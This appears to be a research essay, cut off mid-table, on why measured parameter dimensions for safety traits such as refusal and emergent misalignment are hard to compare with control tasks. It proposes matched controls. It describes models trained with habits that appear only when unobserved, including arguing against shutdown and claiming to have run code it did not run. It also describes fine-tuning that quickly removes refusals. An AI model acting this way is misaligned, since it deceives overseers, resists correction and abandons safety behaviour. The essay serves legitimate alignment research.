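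In one experiment, Kane and colleagues used five versions of Qwen3 8B, each with a different bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt suggested that no one would review the answers. The habits included endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks and arguing against being shut down. They then trained every version on every habit. Four of the five versions learned their own habit almost as well with 5% of the parameters as with all of them, but did not learn the other habits nearly as well. The exception was the version that left tasks unfinished, a habit that none of the versions learned easily.

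They found a similar difference in Qwen3.6 35B, which they hadn't trained to hide anything. Another team's large prompt search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Training with 5% of the adapter's parameters recovered 0.64 of the full score for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

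Prior tendency can explain why some of these three behaviours and the five hidden habits took fewer parameters than others. The safety label can't, because they are all undesirable. This is strong evidence that $b$ in the regression is negative for safety traits as well as for skills.

It is much weaker evidence that $c$ is zero. Kane and colleagues also tested seven versions of Qwen3 14B with other hidden habits, some of them fairly harmless, such as defending inanimate objects. With 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters, these versions learned related behaviours more readily than the ordinary model did. So a prior tendency makes harmless habits easier to learn too. But estimating $c$ requires comparing a safety trait and a harmless habit with equally strong prior tendencies, and the experiment didn't match their strength.

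These fractions are also far from intrinsic dimensions, since even 5% of an adapter for a model this large can be hundreds of thousands of parameters or more. Because training stopped after a fixed number of steps, a low score may mean the behaviour was slow to learn rather than that it needed more dimensions.

Kane and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B fit poorly with the simplest form of the third view. This model is known to express apparent distress in long conversations. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters brought out distress about as strongly as training all of them, although in a separate comparison with other models the figure was 15% to 25%. Getting Gemma to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25% of the parameters.

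Gemma already had a tendency towards distress, but there was no reason to think it had one towards Greek or birds. That difference could explain a result that someone who counts distress as a safety trait might read as $R \ge 5$. Gemma can presumably write Greek, though, and a one-line instruction would probably be enough to make it do so. All three behaviours would then count as elicitation, yet they took very different numbers of parameters. The model's prior tendencies seem to have mattered more than its abilities. A control for refusal therefore has to match refusal in prior tendency, as well as being something the model can already do.

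## Why current measures of subspace size do not compare across tasks

$R$ divides one dimension by another, so even when the control matches refusal in prior tendency, $R$ is meaningful only if both dimensions are the same kind of number, measured in the same way. Published dimensions differ in what they count, how long the training examples were, what counted as success, how the researchers trained the model and how they scored its behaviour. Some of these differences can change a dimension by a factor of ten or more, which could easily hide a real threefold effect of safety or create a false one.

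### Several quantities share one name

Researchers have used "dimension" or "rank" for at least five quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient rank | Directions per weight matrix that restricted training needs | 1 for refusal |
| Stable rank | Important directions in the update that unrestricted training made | 40 to 100 for the same refusals |
| Gradient spectrum | Directions that hold most of a gradient's energy | 20 hold 92% for refusal |
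| $d_{90}$ | Trainable numbers in the whole model | 207 for judging paraphrases |
| Activation directions | Directions in a layer's activations that switch a behaviour on or off | 1 for refusal |

The first two rows come from the same model and the same training data. Comparing the sufficient rank of refusal with a stable rank of 60 for a maths task would give $R = 60$, even if rank 1 was also enough for the maths task.

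Counts of activation directions can also differ depending on whether the experimenter adds the directions or removes them. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They prompted the model to show three forms of it: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations under each instruction and under a neutral one. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral activations from the sycophantic ones, then found the directions in which these differences varied most.

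To test whether the top eight directions were sufficient, they ran the neutral instruction and added only the part of the average difference in those directions to the activations at layer 18. This recovered 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards avoiding conflict.

To test whether the directions were necessary, they ran the sycophantic instruction and removed the directions. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and calculated

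$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{removed}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}$ is the effect of removing the same number of random directions, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}}$ is the effect of setting the layer's whole output to zero. Removing 32 directions at layer 22 gave 6.3% for warmth and about 1% for the other two. At layer 18, where adding eight directions had worked well for flattery, removing 32 gave less than 0.3% for all three.

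Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes each form of sycophancy redundantly, so other directions can take over when some are removed. That is plausible, but the removal test was fairly weak. It changed only the last token's activations, so later layers could still get the information from earlier tokens.

The number eight is also hard to interpret. The average difference is a single vector, and the experimenters added the same vector in every situation, so the eight directions only determine how accurately they could build it. In that sense flattery is one-dimensional, just as refusal is. For avoiding conflict, the share recovered was 57%, 153%, 40%, 12% and 55% with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 directions, respectively. These shares rise and fall, and they vary greatly between situations, so they don't show the smallest number of directions that would be enough.

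Similarities between activations can also mislead, because most of what two activations share may have nothing to do with the behaviour. In Jain and colleagues' data, the average activations for any two forms of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. After they subtracted the neutral activations, the similarities fell to between 0.63 and 0.87. Drake and Eberstadt report a larger drop in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The similarity between the directions from risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after they corrected for how unevenly activations spread out in general.

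Of the five quantities, only sufficient rank and $d_{90}$ come from training under a limit, so only they can estimate the smallest update that would work. A comparison between a safety trait and a control should measure both with the same one of these two quantities.

### Short examples have low-rank gradients

The gradient spectrum has a further problem, which is that the length of the training text limits it. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns the activation $x_t$ of each token into an output $y_t = Wx_t$, and the sequence has $n$ tokens. Let $\delta_t = \partial L/\partial y_t$, which is how the loss $L$ changes with the output at token $t$. The same $W$ acts on every token, so by the chain rule its gradient is a sum over tokens:

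$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t x_t^\top.$$

Each term is a column multiplied by a row, so its rank is at most 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the gradient's rank is at most $n$. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves this as a lemma.

Tokens in both the question and the answer count towards $n$, because the answer depends on the question. In the last layer's feed-forward matrices, only the tokens used to predict the answer contribute, so the limit there is even lower.

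The example in Zhang and colleagues' one-example repair has a seven-word question and a nine-word reply, which is probably a few dozen tokens with punctuation and chat-format markers. The rank of the gradient can't exceed the number of tokens, so for a matrix of width 4,096 it is at most a few dozen. The same would be true of a recipe or a greeting of the same length.

Length alone could make a large difference. If the $n$ terms were all equally strong and at right angles to each other, the top 20 directions would hold $20/n$ of the energy, or 80% for a 25-token refusal and 4% for a 500-token maths solution. Real gradients are more concentrated because tokens have a lot in common, but the top 20 directions would still hold a larger share for a short refusal than for a long solution.

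The token limit doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' finding that 20 directions held 86% to 95% of the safety gradient's energy. They define this gradient for a single example, but the energy shares they report imply a longer text. With fewer than 100 tokens, the top 100 directions would hold all the energy, but they held 95% to 98%, depending on the model. In Llama 2 even the top 1,000 held only 99%, so that gradient probably covers more than 1,000 tokens. An average over many refusals would explain this, since 256 refusals of 25 tokens each come to 6,400 tokens. Something other than the token limit must therefore concentrate these gradients, and it might be safety or a feature of all gradients in these models.

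The limit also applies only to a single gradient, not to the full update from training. Ten steps of plain gradient descent on $n$ tokens can build an update of rank $10n$. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can raise the rank of even one step far above $n$. So the repaired model may have changed in many more directions than the gradient's spectrum suggests.

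Length also affects overlaps between gradients. If someone compares one refusal's gradient with the average over a set that includes it, and keeps every direction with non-zero strength, the average's subspace will almost always contain the refusal's. The overlap will then be 1 whatever the examples are about. Zhang and colleagues' overlaps were below 1, so they presumably kept fewer directions. But if they kept 1,000 of 4,096, for example, a random subspace would have an overlap of about 0.24.

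A length-matched control would address all of this with little extra work. The experimenter could use a harmless exchange, such as a user asking the way to the station and the assistant suggesting they ask at the front desk, with the same chat format as the refusal and the same number of tokens in each part. If the figure averages many refusals, the control should average the same number of harmless exchanges. If 20 directions hold about 90% of the energy in both cases, the concentration isn't specific to safety.

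### Ninety per cent of what?

The definition of $d_{90}$ that Aghajanyan and colleagues used asks for 90% of the final score, which is often much less than 90% of the improvement. Let $F$ be the score after full fine-tuning and $B$ the score of a model that has learned nothing about the task. The target is $0.9F$, so the share of the improvement it requires is

$$g = \frac{0.9F - B}{F - B}.$$

In the paraphrase task, about 68% of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 68%. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%, and $g = 8.5/17$, or 50%. If full fine-tuning reaches 90%, $g$ is 59%. RoBERTa-Large's 207 parameters may therefore have recovered only a little over half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 90% of the improvement from 68% to 85% would take a score of 83.3%.

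If full fine-tuning reaches less than about 75.6%, the target falls below 68%, and a model can meet it by always answering "yes". Aghajanyan and colleagues left out models that couldn't beat this strategy even with full fine-tuning, but a model that only just beat it would still have a trivially easy target. This bias makes weak models appear to need few dimensions. Their finding that better models need fewer is more convincing because it appears despite this bias, but the individual numbers are still hard to compare with anything else.

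Refusal has a very different starting point. Suppose a damaged chat model refuses 5% of harmful requests and full fine-tuning raises this to 100%. The target is then 90%, so $g = 85/95$, or about 89%. The same rule therefore requires about 89% of the improvement for refusal but only half of it for paraphrases.

On the logistic curve from the discussion of elicitation, 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and about 3,100 recover 90%. If paraphrases and refusal both followed exactly this curve, the measured dimensions would be 100 for paraphrases and about 2,800 for refusal. $R$ would then be about 0.04, even though the two behaviours need the same number of parameters at every level of recovery.

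The share of improvement recovered depends on the starting score and the highest score training can reach, and both can be uncertain. In the GSM8K experiment by Morris and colleagues, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. If 95% is the most that training can achieve, 13 parameters recovered 15/19 of the improvement, or 79%. But they also write that 120 parameters recovered 95% of the improvement, which implies a ceiling of 96% and lowers the figure for 13 parameters to 75%.

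In the other experiment, which trained on harder problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, 91.8% after training 13 parameters, and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore recovered the whole improvement. By the 90%-of-final-score rule, however, no training was needed, because the model already scored above the threshold of 82.5% (90% of 91.7%).

The starting scores of 76% and 88.2% differ by about 12 points, and 13 parameters added 15 points in the first experiment. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from another team's evaluation, and differences in the prompt or in how the scoring program reads answers might explain the gap. If so, a better prompt alone could have produced up to 12 of the 15 points, and the 13 parameters may mostly have taught the model to answer in the expected way.

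The choice of test matters even when the model and the update stay the same. These are the scores of the 13-parameter model from the second experiment on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | 13 parameters | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 103% |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 74% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 11% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 60% |
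| AIME 24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 76% |
| AMC 23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 75% |

All six benchmarks test maths, yet the gap recovered ranges from 11% to 103%. Some of this variation is noise, since AIME 24 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. But if maths has no single subspace size even within one model, there is no single number to compare with the subspace size for refusal.

It would be better to measure the share of the improvement for both behaviours at many update sizes and compare the whole curves. The experimenter should use the same prompts and scoring for the starting score, the restricted models and the fully fine-tuned model. The fairest choice for $B$ is probably the higher of the untrained model's score with a good prompt and the score from always giving the most common answer.

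### Written answers and rewards

The training method probably has a larger effect than any of these. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on written solutions instead of rewards, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning thus recovered 37% and 42% of the 19-point improvement, whereas reinforcement learning recovered 79% and 100%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. From these results, they estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does.

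Their explanation is based on how much information rewards provide compared with written examples. If the model writes $k$ answers to each problem, the rewards provide at most $k \cdot H$ bits per problem, where $H$ is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With four answers per problem, this limit is about 3.2 bits when 76% of answers are correct and about 1.1 bits when 95% are correct.

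In an invented example, a written solution has 150 tokens, each carrying 0.4 bits that the model couldn't predict. The solution then contains 60 such bits, most of them about wording. Nothing in it marks which bits matter for getting the answer right, so a tiny adapter trained on it uses much of its capacity to imitate the style. When the adapter is trained with rewards instead, details that don't affect correctness vary between attempts, and their effects tend to cancel out.

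This explanation is reasonable, but Morris and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and they tested only maths. They also note that the written solutions came from outside the model. Training on correct answers written by the model might narrow the difference, because the model would already predict their wording well.

We can use the estimate of 100 to 1,000 to roughly correct the comparison between Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal update and the 7B model's maths updates. Dividing the 303,000 parameters for refusal by 100 to 1,000 gives roughly 300 to 3,000, against 196 to 392 for maths, so refusal then seems to need a similar number of parameters to maths, or more. But this correction is probably too large, because refusals are short and often use stock phrases, which leaves less wording to imitate. We can't work out the right factor for refusals from the maths results.

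The experimenter can avoid the problem by training both behaviours with both methods. Refusal is easy to reward, because a judge only has to decide whether the model refused. If $R$ is about the same for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the training method doesn't explain its value. If the two values differ by a factor of ten, $R$ depends on the training method as well as on refusal.

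The measured dimension also depends on how carefully the experimenter tunes each run. Smaller updates often need different learning rates, so Morris and colleagues tried seven for each update size and kept the best, averaging over three random seeds. A team that tuned this way for refusal but used a single learning rate for the control would overestimate the control's dimension, and therefore $R$.

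### Rank can change what the model learns

Measuring a sufficient dimension by raising the rank until training succeeds assumes that a larger update can only do the same thing better. Drake and Eberstadt's results on emergent misalignment are a clear counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and then asked eight general questions that had nothing to do with code. These are the results for LoRA at four ranks:

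| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

As the rank rose, the model became less misaligned in general and, somewhat unevenly, better at writing insecure code. Each row comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. In a separate experiment, which Drake and Eberstadt repeated with four more random seeds, rank-32 LoRA gave 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%. Training on secure code gave roughly 0.1% to 0.2% with either method.

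$d_{90}$ doesn't make sense for a curve like this. If the target is 90% of the misalignment from full fine-tuning, which is less than 0.3%, every rank in the table reaches it. If the target is 90% of the misalignment at rank 1, rank 1 reaches it and rank 8 doesn't. Rank 1 is enough to cause emergent misalignment, but this doesn't show how many dimensions the training task needs, because at rank 1 the model had hardly learned to write insecure code.

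The activations suggest that the model learns different things from the two methods. Drake and Eberstadt computed a misalignment direction with the same kind of subtraction used to find the refusal direction. Training at rank 1 moved the model in this direction, with a cosine similarity of +0.17. The similarity fell to +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

They also reduced the update from full fine-tuning to its single strongest direction per matrix, and the result still pointed away from misalignment, at about −0.12. So cutting a trained update down to rank 1 and training at rank 1 can have opposite effects. This is a serious problem for estimating sufficient dimension by compressing or projecting a finished update, as Ponkshe and colleagues did for safety and maths.

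To test whether the misalignment direction causes misaligned behaviour, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to the activations of another with the same pretraining. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The effect is real but small. Because random directions can also make some answers look misaligned, the 1.3% at rank 64 is weak evidence of misalignment. In the 7B and 14B models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the pattern in the table may not hold for models of other sizes.

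It doesn't hold for all datasets either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that misalignment rose steadily as LoRA rank increased from 4 to 128. With full fine-tuning, all 24 tested combinations of model and dangerous dataset had misalignment rates between 17% and 37%. On a dataset of subtle misinformation, the rates for Qwen models were 12–18% with LoRA and 28–34% with full fine-tuning.

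These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Drake and Eberstadt also found that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. When they kept only some of that update's directions, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more. They suggest that fitting openly harmful data, such as bad advice, leads to general misalignment with any method, while insecure code, which looks like ordinary code, does so only when a low rank prevents the model from learning the narrow skill. This explanation is tentative because their direct measure of the distance between each dataset and general misalignment was weak.

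Experiments that compare safety traits with controls should check that the small update has the same effect as the large one. The experimenter could test the restricted model and the fully fine-tuned one on prompts outside the training task, and count a rank as sufficient only if the two also behave alike there. A low-rank update that makes a model refuse everything would then not count as having restored its original refusals.

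### Longer answers can look like faster learning

Differences between datasets can also make a shift look quicker or deeper than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and tried a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters across the model.

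The model initially seemed to realign very quickly. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 safe examples and stayed low even during the second round of risky training. A reader might conclude that alignment takes only a tiny update and that misalignment is easy to remove permanently.

Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. They concluded that the difference in length largely explained the apparently instant realignment. Bad medical advice showed similar trends, but they tested only one model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

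They don't establish why length mattered, but there are at least two plausible reasons. If the safe answers were three times as long as the risky ones, 40 safe examples would contain as many tokens as 120 risky examples, so counting examples would understate how much the model had trained. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, which leave more room for warnings and qualifications that a judge would score as aligned.

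The one-example repair of refusal could have the reverse problem, because the reply it trains on is so short. A model that learned to answer everything in a dozen words would produce few usable harmful instructions, whether or not it had learned to refuse. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the repaired models kept their maths scores and maths takes longer answers. Training the damaged model on an equally short reply to a harmless question would test whether brevity alone makes harmful answers less common.

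For a fair comparison, the safety data and the control data need to match in answer length, number of tokens and format, and to differ from the model's usual answers by about the same amount. If the model normally writes 200 words, training it on 10-word refusals teaches it both to refuse and to be brief, while training it on a control with 200-word answers teaches it only the control behavior.

### Cut-offs turn gradual change into jumps

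Many studies of emergent misalignment, including the last two, use a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The resulting measure is the percentage of misaligned answers, which can change abruptly even when the scores change gradually.

As an invented example, suppose that every tenfold increase in trainable parameters lowers the average alignment score by 10 points, and that the scores always follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

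| Trainable parameters | Average score | Share of the total change | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 60 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 67% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 83% | 84.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100% | 97.7% |

The average falls in equal steps, but the last column shows little change with fewer than 1,000 parameters. Reaching half of the total change takes 1,000 parameters by the average score and about 10,000 by the cut-off. If the experimenter scored a safety trait by the cut-off and a control by its average, $R$ at the halfway point would be 0.1 even if both had shifted in the same way.

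Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that some apparently sudden gains in language models' abilities look gradual under a smoother measure. Drake and Eberstadt say this argument applies to their own comparison of model sizes. They saw misalignment rise sharply between the 14B and 32B models, but a gradual change in the underlying scores could produce a similar pattern.

Studies with the same cut-offs can still report different misalignment rates because they divide by different totals. Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, which gave a rate of 4.8% when they repeated the original insecure-code experiment. Dividing by coherent answers alone gave 6.6%. The choice of total also affects how strongly misalignment seems to depend on rank. From rank 1 to rank 64, misalignment fell by a factor of 8 among all answers and by a factor of 5 among coherent prose. The factors differ partly because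 prose fell from about 80% of answers to 12%, as the higher-rank models often replied in code.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses the same cut-offs but excludes refusals, code and answers without a usable judge score. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives misaligned answers to 10, this method gives a misalignment rate of 20%, while dividing by all answers gives 10%. Excluding refusals would be especially bad for comparing refusal with another trait, because training that changed only the number of refusals would also appear to change the misalignment rate.

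The judge's errors matter most when the rates are low. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers, but the remaining 2.2% is nearly as large as the difference between 3.4% and 0.3%. Judge errors would probably affect both training methods similarly, and the difference appeared again with new random seeds, so it is unlikely to come from the judge alone. A difference of one percentage point between a safety trait and its control would be much less trustworthy.

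Reporting the average score next to the percentage would help. Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure. That seems right for broad misalignment, but refusal has a reasonable substitute. The experimenter can write one refusal and one helpful answer for each harmful request, then measure how much more probability the model assigns to the refusal. The same calculation works for a control such as formal and casual replies, with pairs of answers matched in length. Because the calculation covers only answers written in advance, someone still has to check what the model writes on its own.

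## Control tasks matched for difficulty

A team that measures two behaviours in exactly the same way still has to choose which behaviour to compare with the safety trait. Refusing a request and solving a competition problem differ in so many ways that a large $R$ between them would be weak evidence about safety. Researchers studying what language models encode faced a similar problem in 2019 and built a task specifically for the comparison.

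### Where control tasks come from

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A high score could mean that the activations encode the property, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with each word.

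Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the first was much better at memorising random ones. The control also changed the comparison between two layers of ELMo, the language model they studied. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

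### What carries over to fine-tuning

The idea is useful mainly because the control has the same form as the real task. Hewitt and Liang used the same sentences and 45 possible tags for both, and drew the control's tags at random, with each about as common as in the real data. A control for refusal should likewise use similar prompts and replies, in the same proportions.

Random labels carry over less well, because almost any behaviour with a learnable rule would look compact by comparison. Li and colleagues in effect ran such a control when they shuffled the labels on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with a $d_{90}$ of 750 on the real labels needed 190,000 on the shuffled ones, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. (They scored the shuffled version on the training images, because nothing can predict random labels for new images.) With random labels as the control, digit recognition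 would have an $R$ of about 250.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise random labels for a related reason. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any new word, so the task barely resembles natural language. They also point out that many users of simple probes care about how easy information is to extract, but researchers had hardly tried to define this. "Difficulty" in fine-tuning is equally vague unless its components are specified.

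Subtracting control accuracy from real-task accuracy doesn't carry over to fine-tuning either, because the subtraction is valid only if the probe alone can learn the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompted the whole pretrained model instead of training a separate probe, and the model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Fine-tuning always involves the whole model, so the control's dimension is a second measurement to compare with the trait's dimension, not a baseline of pure memorisation to subtract from it.

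A more recent use of the method shows how to design a control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In a refusal experiment, the shortcut might be that harmful requests contain telltale words or are unusually short, and the control's prompts should contain a shortcut that works about as well.

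### What difficulty includes

At least six properties of a behaviour could change its dimension without having anything to do with safety:

| Property | Why it matters | How to match it to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Each choice that doesn't follow from earlier ones is another thing to get right | Compare where in the reply training changes the model's predictions |
| Answer length | Longer answers contain more wording to imitate | Use the same number of tokens |
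| Label entropy | The model must learn when to show the behaviour as well as how | Show it on the same share of prompts |
| Variety of prompts | A narrow topic may need only a narrow rule | Use as many topics and phrasings |
| Room for improvement | It determines what recovering 90% requires | Match the starting and final scores |
| Breadth of transfer | New topics require a general rule, while familiar prompts allow memorising | Hold out equally unfamiliar topics for testing |

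Label entropy is easy to overlook when matching tasks for difficulty. If every training prompt is harmful and every reply is a refusal, the entropy is zero, and the model can fit the data by refusing everything. The one-example repair and the rank-1 refusal training both used data of this kind. If half the prompts are harmless and get a normal answer, the entropy is one bit per prompt. A quiz with four equally likely options has an entropy of two bits per question. Comparing refusal-only training with such a quiz would confound the effect of safety content with the effect of having to make a decision.

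To count independent decisions, one could let $k_t$ be the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model at token $t$ of the reply, and calculate

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_t k_t\right)^2}{\sum_t k_t^2}.$$

Like stable rank, $N$ is a soft count. If training to refuse changes the first token's prediction by 4 bits and each of the next 29 by 0.05 bits, $N$ is about 1.8. If training on maths changes the predictions for 20 tokens by half a bit each, $N$ is 20. $N$ is only a rough guide, since one underlying change could affect all 20 tokens.

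Another option is to match tasks by description length, the number of bits needed to send the answers with the model's help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes this measure as an alternative to accuracy for judging probes and reports that it doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

Any measure of difficulty has to be taken on the model under study, because the same task can be harder for one network than another. Li and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every digit image in the same way, which removes no information. $d_{90}$ stayed at 750 for a fully connected network, whose architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours, but rose from 290 to 1,400 for a convolutional network, which relies on that arrangement. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may therefore not be equally hard for the model.

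### When the first few words settle the rest

Refusals differ from most skills in how early the model makes the important choice. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took pretrained models with no safety training, wrote the first few words of each reply for them, and measured how many of the completed replies were harmful:

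| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training needed to teach them little beyond the opening. Removing refusals can be just as quick. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and its output changed most in the first few tokens.

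Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for shallow refusal training. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction there is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. In the two Llama models they tested, these probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to be useful. The measurements fit the explanation, but the theorem describes models that are more confident than real ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow refusal training to gradients concentrating on early tokens.

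A behaviour like refusal may need little more than a constant offset. Let $g$ be the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for starting a refusal, minus its logit for starting to comply. With only these two options, the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Suppose a damaged model has $g$ between −3 and −1 on harmful requests, so it refuses 5% to 27% of the time. Adding the same vector to the final activations for every prompt raises every $g$ by the same amount. If that amount is 5, the model refuses harmful requests 88% to 98% of the time, but it refuses a harmless request that had $g = -9$ before the shift only 2% of the time.

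Adding one vector at a fixed strength works here because the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmless requests started at $g = -4$, the same offset would make the model refuse 73% of them. Restoring refusal of harmful requests alone would then require a change that depends on the prompt, which a fixed offset can't provide.

A multi-step solution is different, because the right token at each step depends on the problem. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time solves only 35% of problems, and it needs 99% per step to solve 90%. Raising the probability of one fixed phrase won't help much with getting every step right. But tasks with many steps don't always require changes in many dimensions. Steering vectors are also constant offsets, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* found that they nearly match full reinforcement learning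 on maths in most cases. The paper's working assumption is that such a vector can only amplify features the model already has. If so, one general change, such as working more carefully, might improve all ten steps at once. The number of steps matters most when the model has to learn each one separately.

Refusal also need not be a single early decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. The right control for refusal therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

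### A ladder of controls for refusal

Suppose the experimenter starts with a chat model that has lost its refusals. The safety data pair harmful requests with short refusals, and an equal number of ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Comparing five control tasks, each less like refusal than the last, would show which differences affect the dimension of the trait shift. Each control behaviour should also be as common in the starting model as refusal is.

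The closest control teaches the model to decline questions about food in the same words it uses to decline harmful requests. Food covers farming, cooking, restaurants and nutrition, so the topic can be about as varied as harm. Answer length, label entropy and the early decision stay the same, so the comparison isolates the harmful content. One weakness is that the model may reuse whatever mechanism it has for refusing harmful requests. An $R$ near 1 would show that the harmful content makes no difference, but refusal in general could still be unusually low-dimensional.

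A style trait tests that possibility. The model could learn to answer food questions formally, with a stock opening such as "Dear enquirer", and everything else in its usual tone. This trait matches the food refusals in topic, proportion of affected prompts and number of tokens, but it involves no refusal. Formality may shape the rest of the reply more than a refusal does, so the experimenter should check $N$ and choose a style that the opening largely determines.

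Training the model to decline by an arbitrary rule is closer to Hewitt and Liang's original design. The experimenter lists 200 ordinary topics, picks 100 at random and trains the model to decline those. The model declines in the same words as in the safety refusals, but it has no existing category that covers the chosen topics. This comparison shows how much a familiar category such as "harmful" or "food" reduces the number of dimensions the shift needs. It can test transfer to new questions about the same topics, but not to new topics.

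The last two controls are skills. A short-answer skill, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, has one decision per prompt, but the reply has to be correct. It isolates the difference between a disposition and a skill. A multi-step skill, such as arithmetic word problems, adds the need for many choices. The three hypotheses make different predictions:

| Control | Safety-specific | Generic | Prior ability |
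|---|---|---|---|
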